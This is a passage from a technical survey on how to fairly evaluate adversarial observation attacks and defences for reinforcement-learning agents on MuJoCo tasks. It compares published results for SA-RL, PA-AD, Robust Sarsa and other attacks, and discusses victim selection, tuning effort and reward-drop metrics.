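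WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) estimates a second value function, for the return under the worst allowed perturbations, and mixes it with the ordinary one during training. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025), WocaR-RL computes this estimate with convex relaxation and gradient steps. The agent therefore trains against an approximate worst case without a learned attacker or extra environment steps.

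ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains an agent against SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues alternate between updating the attacker with the agent fixed and updating the agent with the attacker fixed. The agent learns from the false observations, and using the true states for its updates made the agent worse. On the three smaller tasks, ATLA trains for 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for plain PPO. The strongest version adds SA-PPO's smoothness penalty and uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory between steps.

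PA-ATLA keeps the alternating loop but replaces SA-RL with PA-AD. Sun and colleagues expected the change to save training time. In tests with at most half the usual number of training steps, PA-ATLA agents kept a higher return under PA-AD attack than ATLA agents did on all four tasks.

The 2025 method, VALT-SAC, does not train a separate attacker. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. SAC also trains a critic Q(s, a). Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, under a softened constraint on the attacker, the attacker's value function is the agent's own with the sign reversed, so one critic can serve both. In one version, VALT-SOFT, the simulated attacker shows the agent an allowed false state ŝ with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α), where V(s, ŝ) is the estimated return if the agent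 sees ŝ in state s. A smaller α concentrates the attack on the most harmful false states. The other version, VALT-EPS, gives extra probability to the worst false state that a PGD search finds and spreads the rest evenly over the box. Training takes 0.5 to 3 million steps, depending on the task, compared with 10 to 20 million for the ATLA agents in the same paper.

### How the victim changes the ranking

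These attacked returns come from the tables of Sun and colleagues. Their "ATLA" agent is the recurrent version with the smoothness penalty.

| Task | Victim | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Plain PPO | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

SA-RL is the strongest attack on plain PPO and PA-ATLA, and PA-AD is the strongest on the other two victims. Even the older Robust Sarsa beats SA-RL on the Walker2d agent. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests, Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL on 5 of 28 victims, although some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes.

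In Sun and colleagues' MuJoCo tables, PA-AD gives the lowest return in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and victim. The exceptions are plain PPO on HalfCheetah and PA-ATLA on Hopper. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they claim in the abstract that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks. In the body of the paper, they write more cautiously that it outperforms SA-RL in most cases.

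Even the weaker claim did not hold when Nakanishi and colleagues trained new victims and attackers. They attacked ten agents on each of the four tasks and trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with both PPO and SAC. SA-RL gave the lowest return on 19 of the 40 victims and PA-AD on 12. Comparing the better version of each attack, SA-RL beat PA-AD on 24 of the 40. The attackers and their tuning also changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to the victims alone. But the paper proposes a defence and uses both attacks only as tests, so the team had no obvious reason to favour either.

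One of the oldest methods, a PGD search that minimises the value estimated by the victim's critic, was the strongest attack on another 7 of the 40 agents. All seven were SAC agents, the only ones with the kind of critic this search needs. The search was strongest on 4 of the 8 VALT agents and on 3 of the other 12 SAC agents. It may be more effective against VALT because VALT's critic learns values with a simulated attacker running, which avoids the ordinary critic's error in the fork example. The counts are too small to confirm this explanation.

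### Undefended victims and familiar attacks

Testing only undefended agents can hide large differences between attacks. On Walker2d, PA-AD lowers the agent's return by 282 points more than SA-RL does against plain PPO, but by 1,866 points more against SA-PPO. A plain agent often fails under any competent attack, which leaves little room for a better attack to lower its return further. Testing on plain agents can also make a weak attack look strong. On HalfCheetah, MAD reduces a plain agent's return from 7,117 to 1,836, but reduces SA-PPO's only from 3,632 to 3,624.

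A test can also overstate an agent's robustness by using the attack that the agent was trained against. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on observations corrupted by the critic-based attack. Under that attack, the Hopper agent kept 2,681 of its 2,755 points and the Ant agent kept all 3,469. The SA-RL attack reduced their scores to 291 and −672.

The same problem affects comparisons of attacks, because training a victim against one attack puts that attack at a disadvantage. The table shows the size of this effect in Sun and colleagues' results, using PA-AD's lead over SA-RL (the return under SA-RL minus the return under PA-AD).

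| Task | Victim trained against SA-RL (ATLA) | Victim trained against PA-AD (PA-ATLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 540 | −992 |
| Walker2d | 2,439 | 1,202 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,482 | 1,032 |
| Ant | 3,545 | 708 |

On all four tasks, PA-AD's lead over SA-RL is smaller against PA-ATLA agents, which trained against PA-AD, than against ATLA agents, and on Hopper PA-AD falls behind against the PA-ATLA agent. A paper that tested only ATLA agents would therefore overstate PA-AD's advantage. Nakanishi and colleagues trained their own ATLA and PA-ATLA agents, and PA-AD again did worse relative to SA-RL against the PA-ATLA agents on three of the four tasks, although SA-RL was ahead on six of the eight agents.

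Training with a bound can bias a comparison in the same way as training with an attack. In their main MuJoCo comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-PPO and SA-PPO only with MAD, which maximizes the quantity that SA-PPO's penalty keeps small. On Walker2d at ε = 0.075, RADIAL-PPO scored 4,475 points and SA-PPO scored 3,264. The researchers also called their plain HalfCheetah agent naturally robust up to the same ε because it kept 5,179 of its 5,566 points under MAD. But MAD doesn't use reward, so an attack that does might have done much more damage to any of these agents.

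### Defences that flatten gradients

Some defences stop gradient attacks without removing the weakness, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a Hopper's thigh torque stays at 0.30 for any shift of its readings up to 0.05, then drops steeply to −0.36 at a shift of 0.075. The gradient at the true state is zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow, although a harmful false state lies inside the box. SA-RL could find that state by trial and error, and so could PGD if it started from a random point beyond the flat region. Image classification gives a reason to check for gradient masking, since Oikarinen and colleagues cite work in that field that broke 13 published defences with more advanced attacks.

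A common warning sign of gradient masking is that an attack without gradients beats every gradient attack, but this can also happen when the gradient attacks optimize a poor objective. On the SA-PPO Ant agent, for example, the gradient attack MAD leaves a return of 4,662, which is higher than the clean return of 4,292, while SA-RL, which doesn't use the policy's gradients, leaves 2,511. However, PA-AD does use the policy's gradients, and it reduces the same agent's return to −1,296. The gradients were evidently still informative, so MAD more likely failed because of its objective.

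PA-ATLA on Hopper is a more suspicious case. SA-RL, which uses no gradients, beats PA-AD there by 992 points. Because the agent trained against PA-AD, it could have learned to make the actor's single gradient step useless. It could also have learned a gait that copes with PA-AD's usual manoeuvres, which would be real but narrow robustness. Re-running PA-AD with an actor that takes many steps from random starting points would help separate the two explanations. Sun and colleagues already used 30-step PGD against defended agents on Atari.

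MAD allows a more direct check. At each state that SA-RL visits, the tester can compare the change in the action distribution that SA-RL causes with the largest change that MAD finds from the same state. MAD is supposed to find the maximum, so if SA-RL's change is larger, MAD's search has failed at that state.

### Victims with memory

A recurrent victim's action depends on its memory h as well as on the current observation:

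a_t is drawn from π(· | ŝ_t, h_(t−1)), and h_t = f(h_(t−1), ŝ_t)

The same false state can therefore cause different actions at different times. An attacker that reads only the current true state can't predict the result, so Zhang and colleagues gave their SA-RL attackers an LSTM against victims with memory. A white-box attacker can instead read the victim's memory directly and treat it as part of the state.

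Step-by-step gradient attacks such as MAD measure only how the false state ŝ_t changes the current action, but ŝ_t also changes the agent's memory and therefore its later actions. An attack could slowly corrupt the memory with false states that have almost no immediate effect.

Giving an agent memory does not by itself protect it from attack. SA-RL reduced a plain recurrent HalfCheetah agent's reward from 5,609 to −886. Robust Sarsa reduced it only to 2,899, so the gap between the two attacks was much larger than on the agent without memory. However, Robust Sarsa beat SA-RL on 4 of the 12 recurrent victims in the 2021 tests, compared with 1 of the 16 without memory. This may be because attackers with memory are harder to train, but three of the four recurrent victims were Walker2d agents, so the cause could also be the task.

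When the attacked agent is recurrent, a learned attack with memory has an advantage over one without, and that advantage doesn't come from its search method. Both attackers should have the same kind of network and the same access to the agent's memory.

### Random actions and low clean returns

At test time, a PPO victim can either sample its actions from its policy, as in training, or always take the mean action, as in the tests by Sun and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues. The two versions share weights but are different victims, and their clean returns may differ. Sampling also disrupts an attack that relies on a precise sequence of poses. In the published SA-RL algorithm, the victim samples its actions while the attacker trains, so switching the victim to its mean action for testing changes the problem the attacker learned to solve. Every attack should train and run against the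 same version.

Some defended agents perform so poorly that attacks on them are hard to tell apart. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained against the strongest attacker had lower clean returns than agents given standard training, by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. In theory both kinds of training share the same best policy, but the strong attacker creates many points where learning settles on a policy that is robust but performs poorly.

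On HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained agent had a clean return of 1,412, and six attacks reduced it to between 1,079 and 1,402. The same attacks left the undefended agent with returns between −213 and 4,463. An agent with a low clean return has little to lose, so strong and weak attacks are hard to tell apart. A perturbation can even help a poor agent. The critic-based attack raised the adversarially trained Hopper agent's return from 2,101 to 3,156.

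A tester can set a minimum clean return in advance, such as half the plain agent's clean return on the same task. SA-PPO would just pass on HalfCheetah, where its clean return is 3,632 and the plain agent's is 7,117. The tester can still report results for victims below the minimum, but shouldn't use them to judge which attack is stronger.

### Choosing one agent from many training runs

Two agents can have very different weaknesses even if their training runs differed only in the random seed, or if they are checkpoints from the same run. Zhang and colleagues tested their recurrent, regularised ATLA agent for Hopper at several stages of training. Its reward under the Robust Sarsa attack was 1,089 after 60% of training, 3,181 after 80% and 2,244 at the end.

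The simplest rule is to attack one released agent, which may be unusually strong or weak. Another is to train many agents and attack the most robust. This exaggerates the quality of the defence and can also distort the ranking of attacks. Suppose that 21 agents have an average return of 2,000 under both Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, and that the two returns vary independently across agents, each with a standard deviation of 500. If the tester picks the agent that does best against Robust Sarsa, that agent will return about 2,940 on average under Robust Sarsa but still only about 2,000 under SA-RL. SA-RL then looks more than 900 points stronger, although the two attacks are equally strong.

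Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing the median agent. For each setting, they train 21 agents, attack each with random noise, the critic-based attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and rank the agents by their lowest return under any of these attacks. They then run SA-RL on the median agent only, which saves much computation because SA-RL uses 100 to 200 attackers per agent. The median agent is typical in its response to the first four attacks, but it could be unusually strong or weak against SA-RL, which was not used in the ranking. Using only this agent also leaves out evidence from the other 20 about how often the ranking of attacks changes between agents.

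To compare attacks, it is better to choose the agents without attacking them, so that the attacks' results don't affect the choice. The tester can fix a few random seeds in advance and keep every agent that reaches the minimum clean return.

### Reusing agents or training new ones

If two papers attack the same saved network, any difference in attacked return comes from the attacks and the test conditions. Sun and colleagues relied on this when they reused plain PPO agents from the earlier work. The returns they report under random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL match those in the 2021 paper exactly, including the standard deviations. New test episodes would have given slightly different numbers, so Sun and colleagues probably copied the old results and ran only PA-AD. Copying them is fair if PA-AD attacked the same network files in the same simulator version. Re-running one old attack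 and checking that its return agrees with the copied one would confirm this.

A saved network is a single sample from the training process, even if many attacks are tested on it. Three papers have tested SA-RL and PA-AD on separately trained undefended agents. Each cell gives the return under SA-RL, then under PA-AD. The cells for Nakanishi and colleagues use the better version of each attack.

| Task | Sun and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
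|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636, 160 | 871, 1,460 | 79, 823 |
| Walker2d | 1,086, 804 | 540, 624 | 719, 336 |
| HalfCheetah | −660, −356 | −128, −65 | −213, −69 |
| Ant | −872, −2,580 | 511, −404 | −1,398, −3,107 |

SA-RL is stronger on HalfCheetah in all three papers, and PA-AD is stronger on Ant. On Hopper and Walker2d, which attack is stronger varies by paper. Some of these differences may come from how thoroughly each team tuned its attackers, but a ranking on one Hopper agent is weak evidence about Hopper agents in general.

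Training new agents provides independent evidence, but the new agents may differ from the originals in more than their seed. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the ATLA agent for Ant scored 220 points under the PA-AD attack. Nakanishi and colleagues trained their own ATLA agent, which scored 2,408 under PA-AD. Either the second agent was more robust or the second attack was weaker, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. A tester can distinguish these explanations by running the same attack code on the old agent and the new ones. If the attack reproduces the published return on the old agent, it is working properly, and a different result on the new agents is due to the agents.

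### A panel of victims

For each task, a comparison should include these victims:

| Victim | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO, one released agent and several new ones | A link to earlier results, and a measure of how much the ranking varies between training runs |
| SA-PPO or RADIAL-PPO | A smooth policy, which exposes attacks that change actions without reducing reward |
| ATLA and PA-ATLA, always together | One victim trained against each of the two main learned attacks |
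| A recurrent agent, such as ATLA with an LSTM | A test of whether the attacks can handle memory |
| Plain SAC and VALT-SAC | Victims with a usable critic, on which the older critic-based attack is competitive |

If a paper also includes an agent trained against its own new attack, the panel should include that agent and one trained against the strongest rival attack. WocaR-RL is a reasonable addition, but researchers who train a new WocaR agent should first check that the defence worked. Nakanishi and colleagues' WocaR agent for Ant scored −637 under PA-AD, lower than their plain PPO agent.

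Five new agents of each kind would be a sensible minimum. If two attacks were equally likely to win on each agent, one or the other would win on all five about 6% of the time. The tester should report each agent's clean return, the ε it trained with, whether it has memory, and whether it samples its actions. The training ε matters because it can differ from the test ε. For example, RADIAL-PPO's Walker2d agent trained at 0.075, while the usual test uses 0.05. If the full panel is too large to run, it is better to drop tasks than kinds of agent, and to limit the claim to the remaining tasks.

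## Giving every attack the same tuning effort

Researchers have to train a separate learned attack for each victim in such a panel, and the result depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. An SA-RL attacker may still resemble random noise after 2 million steps if its learning rate is too low, and may never settle on a policy if the rate is too high. A victim's high return under attack may therefore come from poor attack settings rather than from the victim's robustness.

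Researchers train many versions of an attack, called the attacker population, with different settings or random seeds. They report the lowest return that any version reaches, because it is the tightest upper bound on the victim's worst-case return. But the lowest return also depends on the size of the population, so an attack can appear stronger than another simply because researchers trained more versions of it.

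### Tuning for each victim

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) concluded that testers have to tune the PA-AD attack for each defence and can't save compute by reusing settings tuned on one victim. They trained agents with six defences, attacked each agent with 432 PA-AD attackers with different settings, and listed the strongest 5% for each agent, or about 22 settings. They then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 22 with 4 settings in common would score 4/40, or 0.10. The similarity was low across the six defences.

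Chance may account for part of the mismatch, because each setting had only one attacker and an unlucky seed could keep a setting off a list. Repeating the sweep on the same victim with new seeds would show how much the lists differ by chance alone. Whatever the cause, a tester can't tell in advance which settings will work on a new victim.

Fitting the attack to the defence is an idea from image classification, where researchers call such attacks adaptive. Oikarinen and colleagues show why it matters by citing 13 defences that adaptive attacks broke. In that field, adapting an attack can mean changing its objective or search method as well as its settings. A sweep over learning rates changes only the settings, so it won't help much if a victim has learned to make PA-AD's single gradient step useless.

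### The advantage of a larger search

Zhang and colleagues already tuned their attacks for each victim agent in 2021. They ran Robust Sarsa with 30 settings per agent and trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per agent. The SA-RL search varied the learning rates of the attacker's two networks, whether those rates shrank during training, and an exploration bonus. The learning rates ranged from 0.3 to 3 times a reference value, which was the learning rate of the attacker used in training for ATLA agents and the agent's own learning rate for other agents.

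SA-RL therefore had between three and seven times as many attempts as Robust Sarsa. For example, if two equally good attacks both produce attackers whose returns on some victim are normally distributed with mean 3,000 and standard deviation 500, the lowest of 30 returns is about 1,980 on average, and the lowest of 200 is about 1,625. The attack with 200 attempts then looks 355 points stronger. It would also have the lowest return in 87% of such comparisons, because it produced 200 of the 230 attackers and each is equally likely to have the lowest return. That percentage doesn't depend on the returns being normal, as long as both attacks have the same distribution.

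In this example, the larger search gives an advantage of about 0.7 standard deviations. On the undefended agents of 2021, SA-RL beat Robust Sarsa by 158 points on Hopper and 250 on Walker2d. If the attackers' returns had a standard deviation of about 350 points, the larger search alone could explain both results. It is a much less plausible explanation for HalfCheetah and Ant, where SA-RL won by more than 1,100 points, because the standard deviation would have to exceed 1,600.

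The strongest of 200 attackers is likely to be stronger than the strongest of 30, so a developer who wants to know how badly one policy can fail should search for as long as they can. But it is a mistake to credit the attack's algorithm for an advantage that came from a larger search.

### Testing the chosen attacker again

The lowest return is also partly luck. Testers estimate the victim's return under each attacker from a limited number of episodes, so picking the lowest estimate favours attackers whose episodes happened to go badly for the victim.

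Suppose 200 attackers all reduce a victim's return to exactly 2,000 on average, single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 500, and the tester runs 50 episodes per attacker. The 200 averages then have a standard deviation of 500/√50, or about 71, and the lowest is about 1,805, which overstates that attacker's strength. If the tester runs the chosen attacker on 50 new episodes, the expected result is 2,000, because the new episodes had no influence on the choice. Running more episodes per attacker reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 episodes each, the lowest average would still be about 43 points too low.

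A tester should therefore choose the attacker on one set of episodes and report its return on another, with different random seeds. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2026 re-evaluation below describes such a second test. A larger search still has an advantage under this procedure, because it can find an attacker that is also stronger on new episodes.

### The re-evaluation of September 2026

The same three researchers ran a much larger search in a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026). They trained agents with eight methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and attacked one agent for each of the 24 combinations of method and task. Three of the methods were SA-PPO's smoothness penalty ("SA"), RADIAL and WocaR-RL. Two more added SA to RADIAL and to WocaR-RL. The three new methods, called RaC,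 treat robustness as a constraint and adjust the weight of the robustness term during training, raising it when the agent violates the constraint.

Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 attackers at the usual budgets. They ran every attacker for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the returns. The table shows the effort per agent and the number of agents on which each attack produced the lowest return. The step totals are calculated from the training lengths in the paper's appendix.

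| | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 144 | 200 | 432 |
| Attackers (three seeds per setting) | 432 | 600 | 1,296 |
| Training steps, all attackers | 0.37 billion | 1.2 billion | 2.6 billion |
| CPU-hours | 172 | 275 | 935 |
| Strongest on HalfCheetah (8 agents) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Strongest on Hopper (8 agents) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Strongest on Walker2d (8 agents) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
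| Strongest overall (24 agents) | 13 | 8 | 3 |

The search took 1,382 CPU-hours per agent and 33,168 for all 24, which is almost four years on a single CPU. These figures exclude training the agents and the tests used to select them.

The tuning effort was unequal, but a larger search can't explain Robust Sarsa's wins or SA-RL's wins over PA-AD. If the three attacks were equally good, their population sizes would lead to about 13 wins for PA-AD, 6 for SA-RL and 4 or 5 for Robust Sarsa. PA-AD had the largest search but won 3 times, while Robust Sarsa had the smallest and won 13 times. SA-RL had fewer than half as many attackers as PA-AD but beat it on 15 of the 24 agents.

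The counts still don't show that Robust Sarsa is the strongest attack, because many of the margins are tiny. On 15 of the 24 agents, the strongest attack beat the second strongest by less than 100 points, and these agents account for 11 of Robust Sarsa's 13 wins. On the HalfCheetah SA agent, Robust Sarsa beat PA-AD by 1.2 points, 3,795.7 to 3,796.9. Among the nine agents with larger margins, SA-RL won on four, PA-AD on three and Robust Sarsa on two. PA-AD had the largest margin, 1,063 points, on a Walker2d agent trained with one of the RaC methods.

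The results are better evidence against Sun and colleagues' claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks. But the setting may have been unfavourable to PA-AD. The study leaves out undefended agents and Ant, where PA-AD was stronger than SA-RL in all three earlier papers that tested both.

PA-AD's implementation may also matter. In the companion paper, Andam and colleagues report that the original work used the direction-based actor, which they consider suited to discrete actions, and that their own library uses a different objective for continuous actions. They call this the target-action objective in the main text, but the formula in their appendix omits the target. This is probably a misprint. If the code followed the formula, however, the director's choices would not affect the false states.

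The choice of agents could also have affected the ranking. Andam and colleagues trained new agents, discarded those with poor clean returns, and then discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. This screening should make Robust Sarsa look weaker than it is, but Robust Sarsa still won most often. The companion paper describes the screening differently for the nine agents that appear in both papers, as using 20 learned attackers sampled at random.

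Of the agents that passed, the team reported the one that performed best under the full set of attacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported the median agent. Choosing the best agent tends to exclude those in which any one attack exposed a serious weakness, which may be why so many of the margins are small.

The companion paper adds six agents trained against learned attackers, three with ATLA and three with PA-ATLA. Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack on four of them and SA-RL on two. On the PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d, SA-RL reduced the return to 4,701, PA-AD to 3,736 and Robust Sarsa to 1,624. More than 2,300 attackers were available for this agent. A tester who used only the 1,896 from SA-RL and PA-AD would have overestimated its worst-case return by more than 2,000 points, so tuning those two attacks thoroughly would not have made up for leaving out Robust Sarsa.

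### The collapse of WocaR-RL

In the 2026 tables, WocaR-RL agents withstood attacks much better with the SA penalty added. On HalfCheetah, the agent without the penalty earned 5,666 when not attacked and −89 under SA-RL. The agent with the penalty earned 4,786 when not attacked and at least 4,397 under each of the three attacks. On Walker2d, the lowest return was 185 without the penalty and 4,444 with it.

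It would be easy to conclude that WocaR-RL's published robustness came from weak attacks. But the original method already included a penalty of this kind. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, combine the worst-case value estimate with a mechanism that keeps the policy steady under false observations, especially in states where a wrong action would be costly. The companion paper describes this mechanism as a weighted form of the SA penalty, with the weight

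w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q_worst(s, a)

V(s) is the ordinary value of the state, and Q_worst is the estimated value of an action if the attack continues afterwards. The weight is large in states where the worst action would reduce the agent's expected return most.

Andam and colleagues deliberately left out the penalty to measure what each method contributes by itself. The agent that collapsed was therefore trained with only part of the published method. They also report that the released WocaR-RL code never implemented the weights, so an agent trained with that code may be closer to their "WocaR-RL + SA" agent than to the published method.

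Their theory suggests why the penalty matters. They bound the difference between a policy's expected discounted return without an attack and under the worst attack by

−E[A_worst] / (1 − γ) + 2α · E[D]

A_worst measures how good the agent's normal actions are if an attack follows, and D is the total variation distance between its normal action distribution and the one under attack. Without the penalty, WocaR-RL improves only the first term, so an agent can choose good actions at every true state and still switch to terrible ones when its readings shift slightly. The constant α is 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)². This corrects an error in the 2020 bound, but the correction adds only about 1% at γ = 0.99. The bound is as loose as the older one, so it explains the role of the penalty but doesn't predict how far the return will fall.

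"WocaR-RL" can refer to agents whose attacked returns differ by more than 4,000 points, so a paper that uses one as a victim should list the terms in that agent's training loss.

### What to hold equal

Testers could equalise the number of attackers, the environment steps, the number of times the attack queries the victim, or the computing time, and each choice leads to a different comparison. The table shows how many attackers each attack in the 2026 study could have trained with only the resources Robust Sarsa used, based on the average resource use per attacker in that study.

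| Held equal | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 432 | 432 | 432 |
| Training steps (374 million) | 432 | 187 | 187 |
| CPU-hours (172) | 432 | 375 | 238 |

Counting attackers is easy, but it gives the same weight to one that takes little compute to train and one that takes a lot. The count also depends on how the researchers build the grid. PA-AD's grid in 2026 had 432 settings partly because it included two activation functions and two clipping ranges. If one of these choices made no difference, half of the settings would nearly duplicate the other half, and the search would be narrower than its size suggests.

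Environment steps are a natural measure of tuning effort for attacks that learn by trial and error. They don't work for MAD, which needs no environment steps before the test, so a limit on them would leave its tuning unlimited. MAD's equivalent of tuning is to take more gradient steps and restart the search from more random points.

Victim queries include that work because they count every evaluation of the victim's policy. An SA-RL attacker uses one query per training step. PA-AD uses at least one more query, plus a gradient, and an actor with 30 gradient steps would use about 30 more. Queries are the best measure when access to the victim is the main constraint, as it would be for someone testing a sealed controller. The tester should count gradient queries separately, since a black-box attacker can't make them.

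Computing time covers every kind of work, but it depends on the code and the machine. Sun and colleagues found that a PA-AD attacker trains faster than an SA-RL attacker, but in the 2026 study PA-AD took 0.72 CPU-hours and SA-RL took 0.46. A limit on computing time would therefore have favoured a different attack in each study.

For a claim about algorithms, the best compromise is to give every attack the same computing time, in one code base and on one type of machine, and to also report the steps and queries. This time limit should include the episodes used to choose among attackers. In the 2026 study, testing each attacker on 1,000 episodes of HalfCheetah took 1 million steps, half as many as training an SA-RL attacker. Testing every attacker on 50 episodes first, and then only the best 20 on more, would free most of that time for training.

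None of these measures includes the researchers' own work. The designers of a new attack may have spent months adjusting its search ranges, possibly on the same victims used in the results, while the older attacks run with ranges from papers about other victims. To reduce this advantage, the tester can adjust every attack's ranges on a few practice victims, then keep those ranges unchanged for the comparison on victims that no one has used for tuning.

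### Plotting the best attack against effort

Even when every attack gets the same tuning effort, the amount of effort can determine which attack looks stronger. In this invented example, the agent's return under a steady attack averages 2,300 across attackers, with a standard deviation of 200. Under an erratic attack, it averages 3,000, with a standard deviation of 500. Both distributions are normal, and the table shows the expected lowest return.

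| Attackers trained | Steady attack | Erratic attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,990 | 2,230 |
| 30 | 1,890 | 1,980 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 1,745 |
| 200 | 1,750 | 1,625 |

The steady attack would look stronger in a paper that trained 30 attackers of each kind, but the erratic one would look stronger in a paper that trained 200. A plot of the best return against tuning effort shows both results and the point where the ranking of the two attacks reverses.

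The tester doesn't need to run a separate search for each point on the curve. Suppose that N attackers have returns r_1 to r_N, sorted from lowest to highest. If the tester had trained only k of them, chosen at random, the expected lowest return would have been

E(k) = Σ_i r_i · C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, and the fraction is the probability that attacker i is the best of the k. If the returns under four attackers are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, the expected lowest return is 2,500 for one attacker, about 1,667 for two, 1,250 for three and 1,000 for all four. Multiplying k by the average number of steps, queries or CPU-hours per attacker converts the horizontal axis to that unit. To keep lucky episodes from lowering the curve, the tester can sort the attackers by their returns in half of the episodes and take r_i from the other half.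 The formula assumes the search tries its settings in random order, so a search that uses earlier results to pick the next setting has to be repeated several times instead.

The closest published result to such a curve is in the companion paper, where Andam and colleagues attacked PA-ATLA agents with Robust Sarsa, using 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly chosen settings, and compared the results with the full grid. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the grid, but larger searches came closer. This fits the probability that at least one of k random settings is among the strongest 5%, which is 1 − 0.95^k, or 30% for 7 settings, 51% for 14, 76% for 28 and 94% for 56. A few dozen settings may therefore be enough to find a good attack, although the strongest one can be much stronger than the rest of that 5%.

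If one attack's curve is lower at every level of tuning effort, by more than chance would explain, the ranking doesn't depend on effort within the range tested. If the curves cross, the tester has to state the effort at which the ranking holds. If the losing attack's curve is still falling steeply where the search ended, the tester should extend the search before naming a winner. A flat curve shows only that trying more settings from the same ranges is unlikely to help. A different attack may still do far more damage, as Robust Sarsa did on the PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d.

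## Measuring how much reward an attack removes

An attack that leaves a victim with a return of 1,000 has removed 6,000 points if the clean return was 7,000, but only 400 if it was 1,400. Papers therefore often report the reward lost, in points or as a percentage, instead of the attacked return. The choice between these metrics can't change which attack ranks as strongest on a single victim and task, but it can when a paper averages over several tasks or compares results from different victims.

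Let J_0 be the clean return and J the attacked return. The absolute drop is J_0 − J, and the percentage drop is 100 · (J_0 − J) / J_0. For one victim on one task, J_0 is the same for every attack, so if J_0 is positive, attacks rank in the same order by attacked return, absolute drop or percentage drop.

In this invented example, attacks A and B face the same two victims, one on each task:

| | Clean return | Return under A | Return under B | Drop under A | Drop under B |
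|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3,000 | 600 | 1,500 | 2,400 (80%) | 1,500 (50%) |
| Task 2 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 4,500 (75%) | 6,000 (100%) |
| Mean | 4,500 | 1,050 | 750 | 3,450 (77.5%) | 3,750 (75%) |

Attack A causes the larger mean percentage drop, but attack B causes the larger mean absolute drop. The percentage divides each lost point by the task's clean return, so a point lost on task 1 counts twice as much as a point lost on task 2. Mean attacked return ranks the attacks in the same order as mean absolute drop, because the two add up to the mean clean return, which is the same for both attacks.

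The measures can disagree only because each attack leaves the lower return on one of the two tasks. If A had left the lower return on both, every average with positive weights would rank A as the stronger attack. If a paper reports the clean and attacked returns for each victim, readers can check whether the choice of average matters.

The measures in this section have these formulas:

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
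|---|---|---|
| Attacked return | J | Tasks with large rewards dominate an average |
| Absolute drop | J_0 − J | The same, and it favours victims with little to lose |
| Percentage drop | 100 · (J_0 − J) / J_0 | Exceeds 100% if J is negative |
| Scaled drop | (J_0 − J) / (J_0 − F) | Depends on the chosen floor F |
| Area under a budget curve | average of J(ε) for ε from 0 to ε_max | Depends on ε_max |
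| Success rate | share of episodes with a return below τ | Depends on the threshold τ |
| Mean over K attacks | (J_1 + … + J_K) / K | Weak attacks raise it |
| Worst over K attacks | the lowest of J_1, …, J_K | Depends on the strongest attack included |

### Percentage drops on undefended agents

The returns that Sun and colleagues published for undefended PPO agents give these percentage drops:

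| Task | Clean return | Drop under SA-RL | Drop under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 79.9% | 94.9% |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 109.3% | 105.0% |
| Ant | 5,687 | 115.3% | 145.4% |
| Mean | | 95.1% | 106.8% |

A drop of 145% means the Ant agent lost its whole clean return and then another 45% of it, ending with a return of −2,580. Hopper's drop can hardly exceed 100%, because a fallen Hopper keeps the reward it has already earned. Averaging the drops over the four tasks therefore gives the most weight to tasks where a robot can earn negative rewards for a long time.

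PA-AD leads SA-RL by an average of 11.8 percentage points, but 64% of that lead comes from Ant. Without Ant, the lead is 5.7 points. When drops are measured in absolute reward, Ant accounts for 79% of PA-AD's lead, partly because SA-RL's win on HalfCheetah cancels some of PA-AD's wins on the other two tasks. Neither average on its own shows that most of the lead comes from one robot.

### Choosing a floor

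The percentage drop counts a return of zero as total failure, but zero means something different on each task. A motionless HalfCheetah earns about 0, while a motionless Hopper earns about 1,000. The scaled drop replaces zero with a reference return F for each task, called the floor. The scaled drop is 0 if the attack leaves the victim's return unchanged and 1 if the return falls to the floor.

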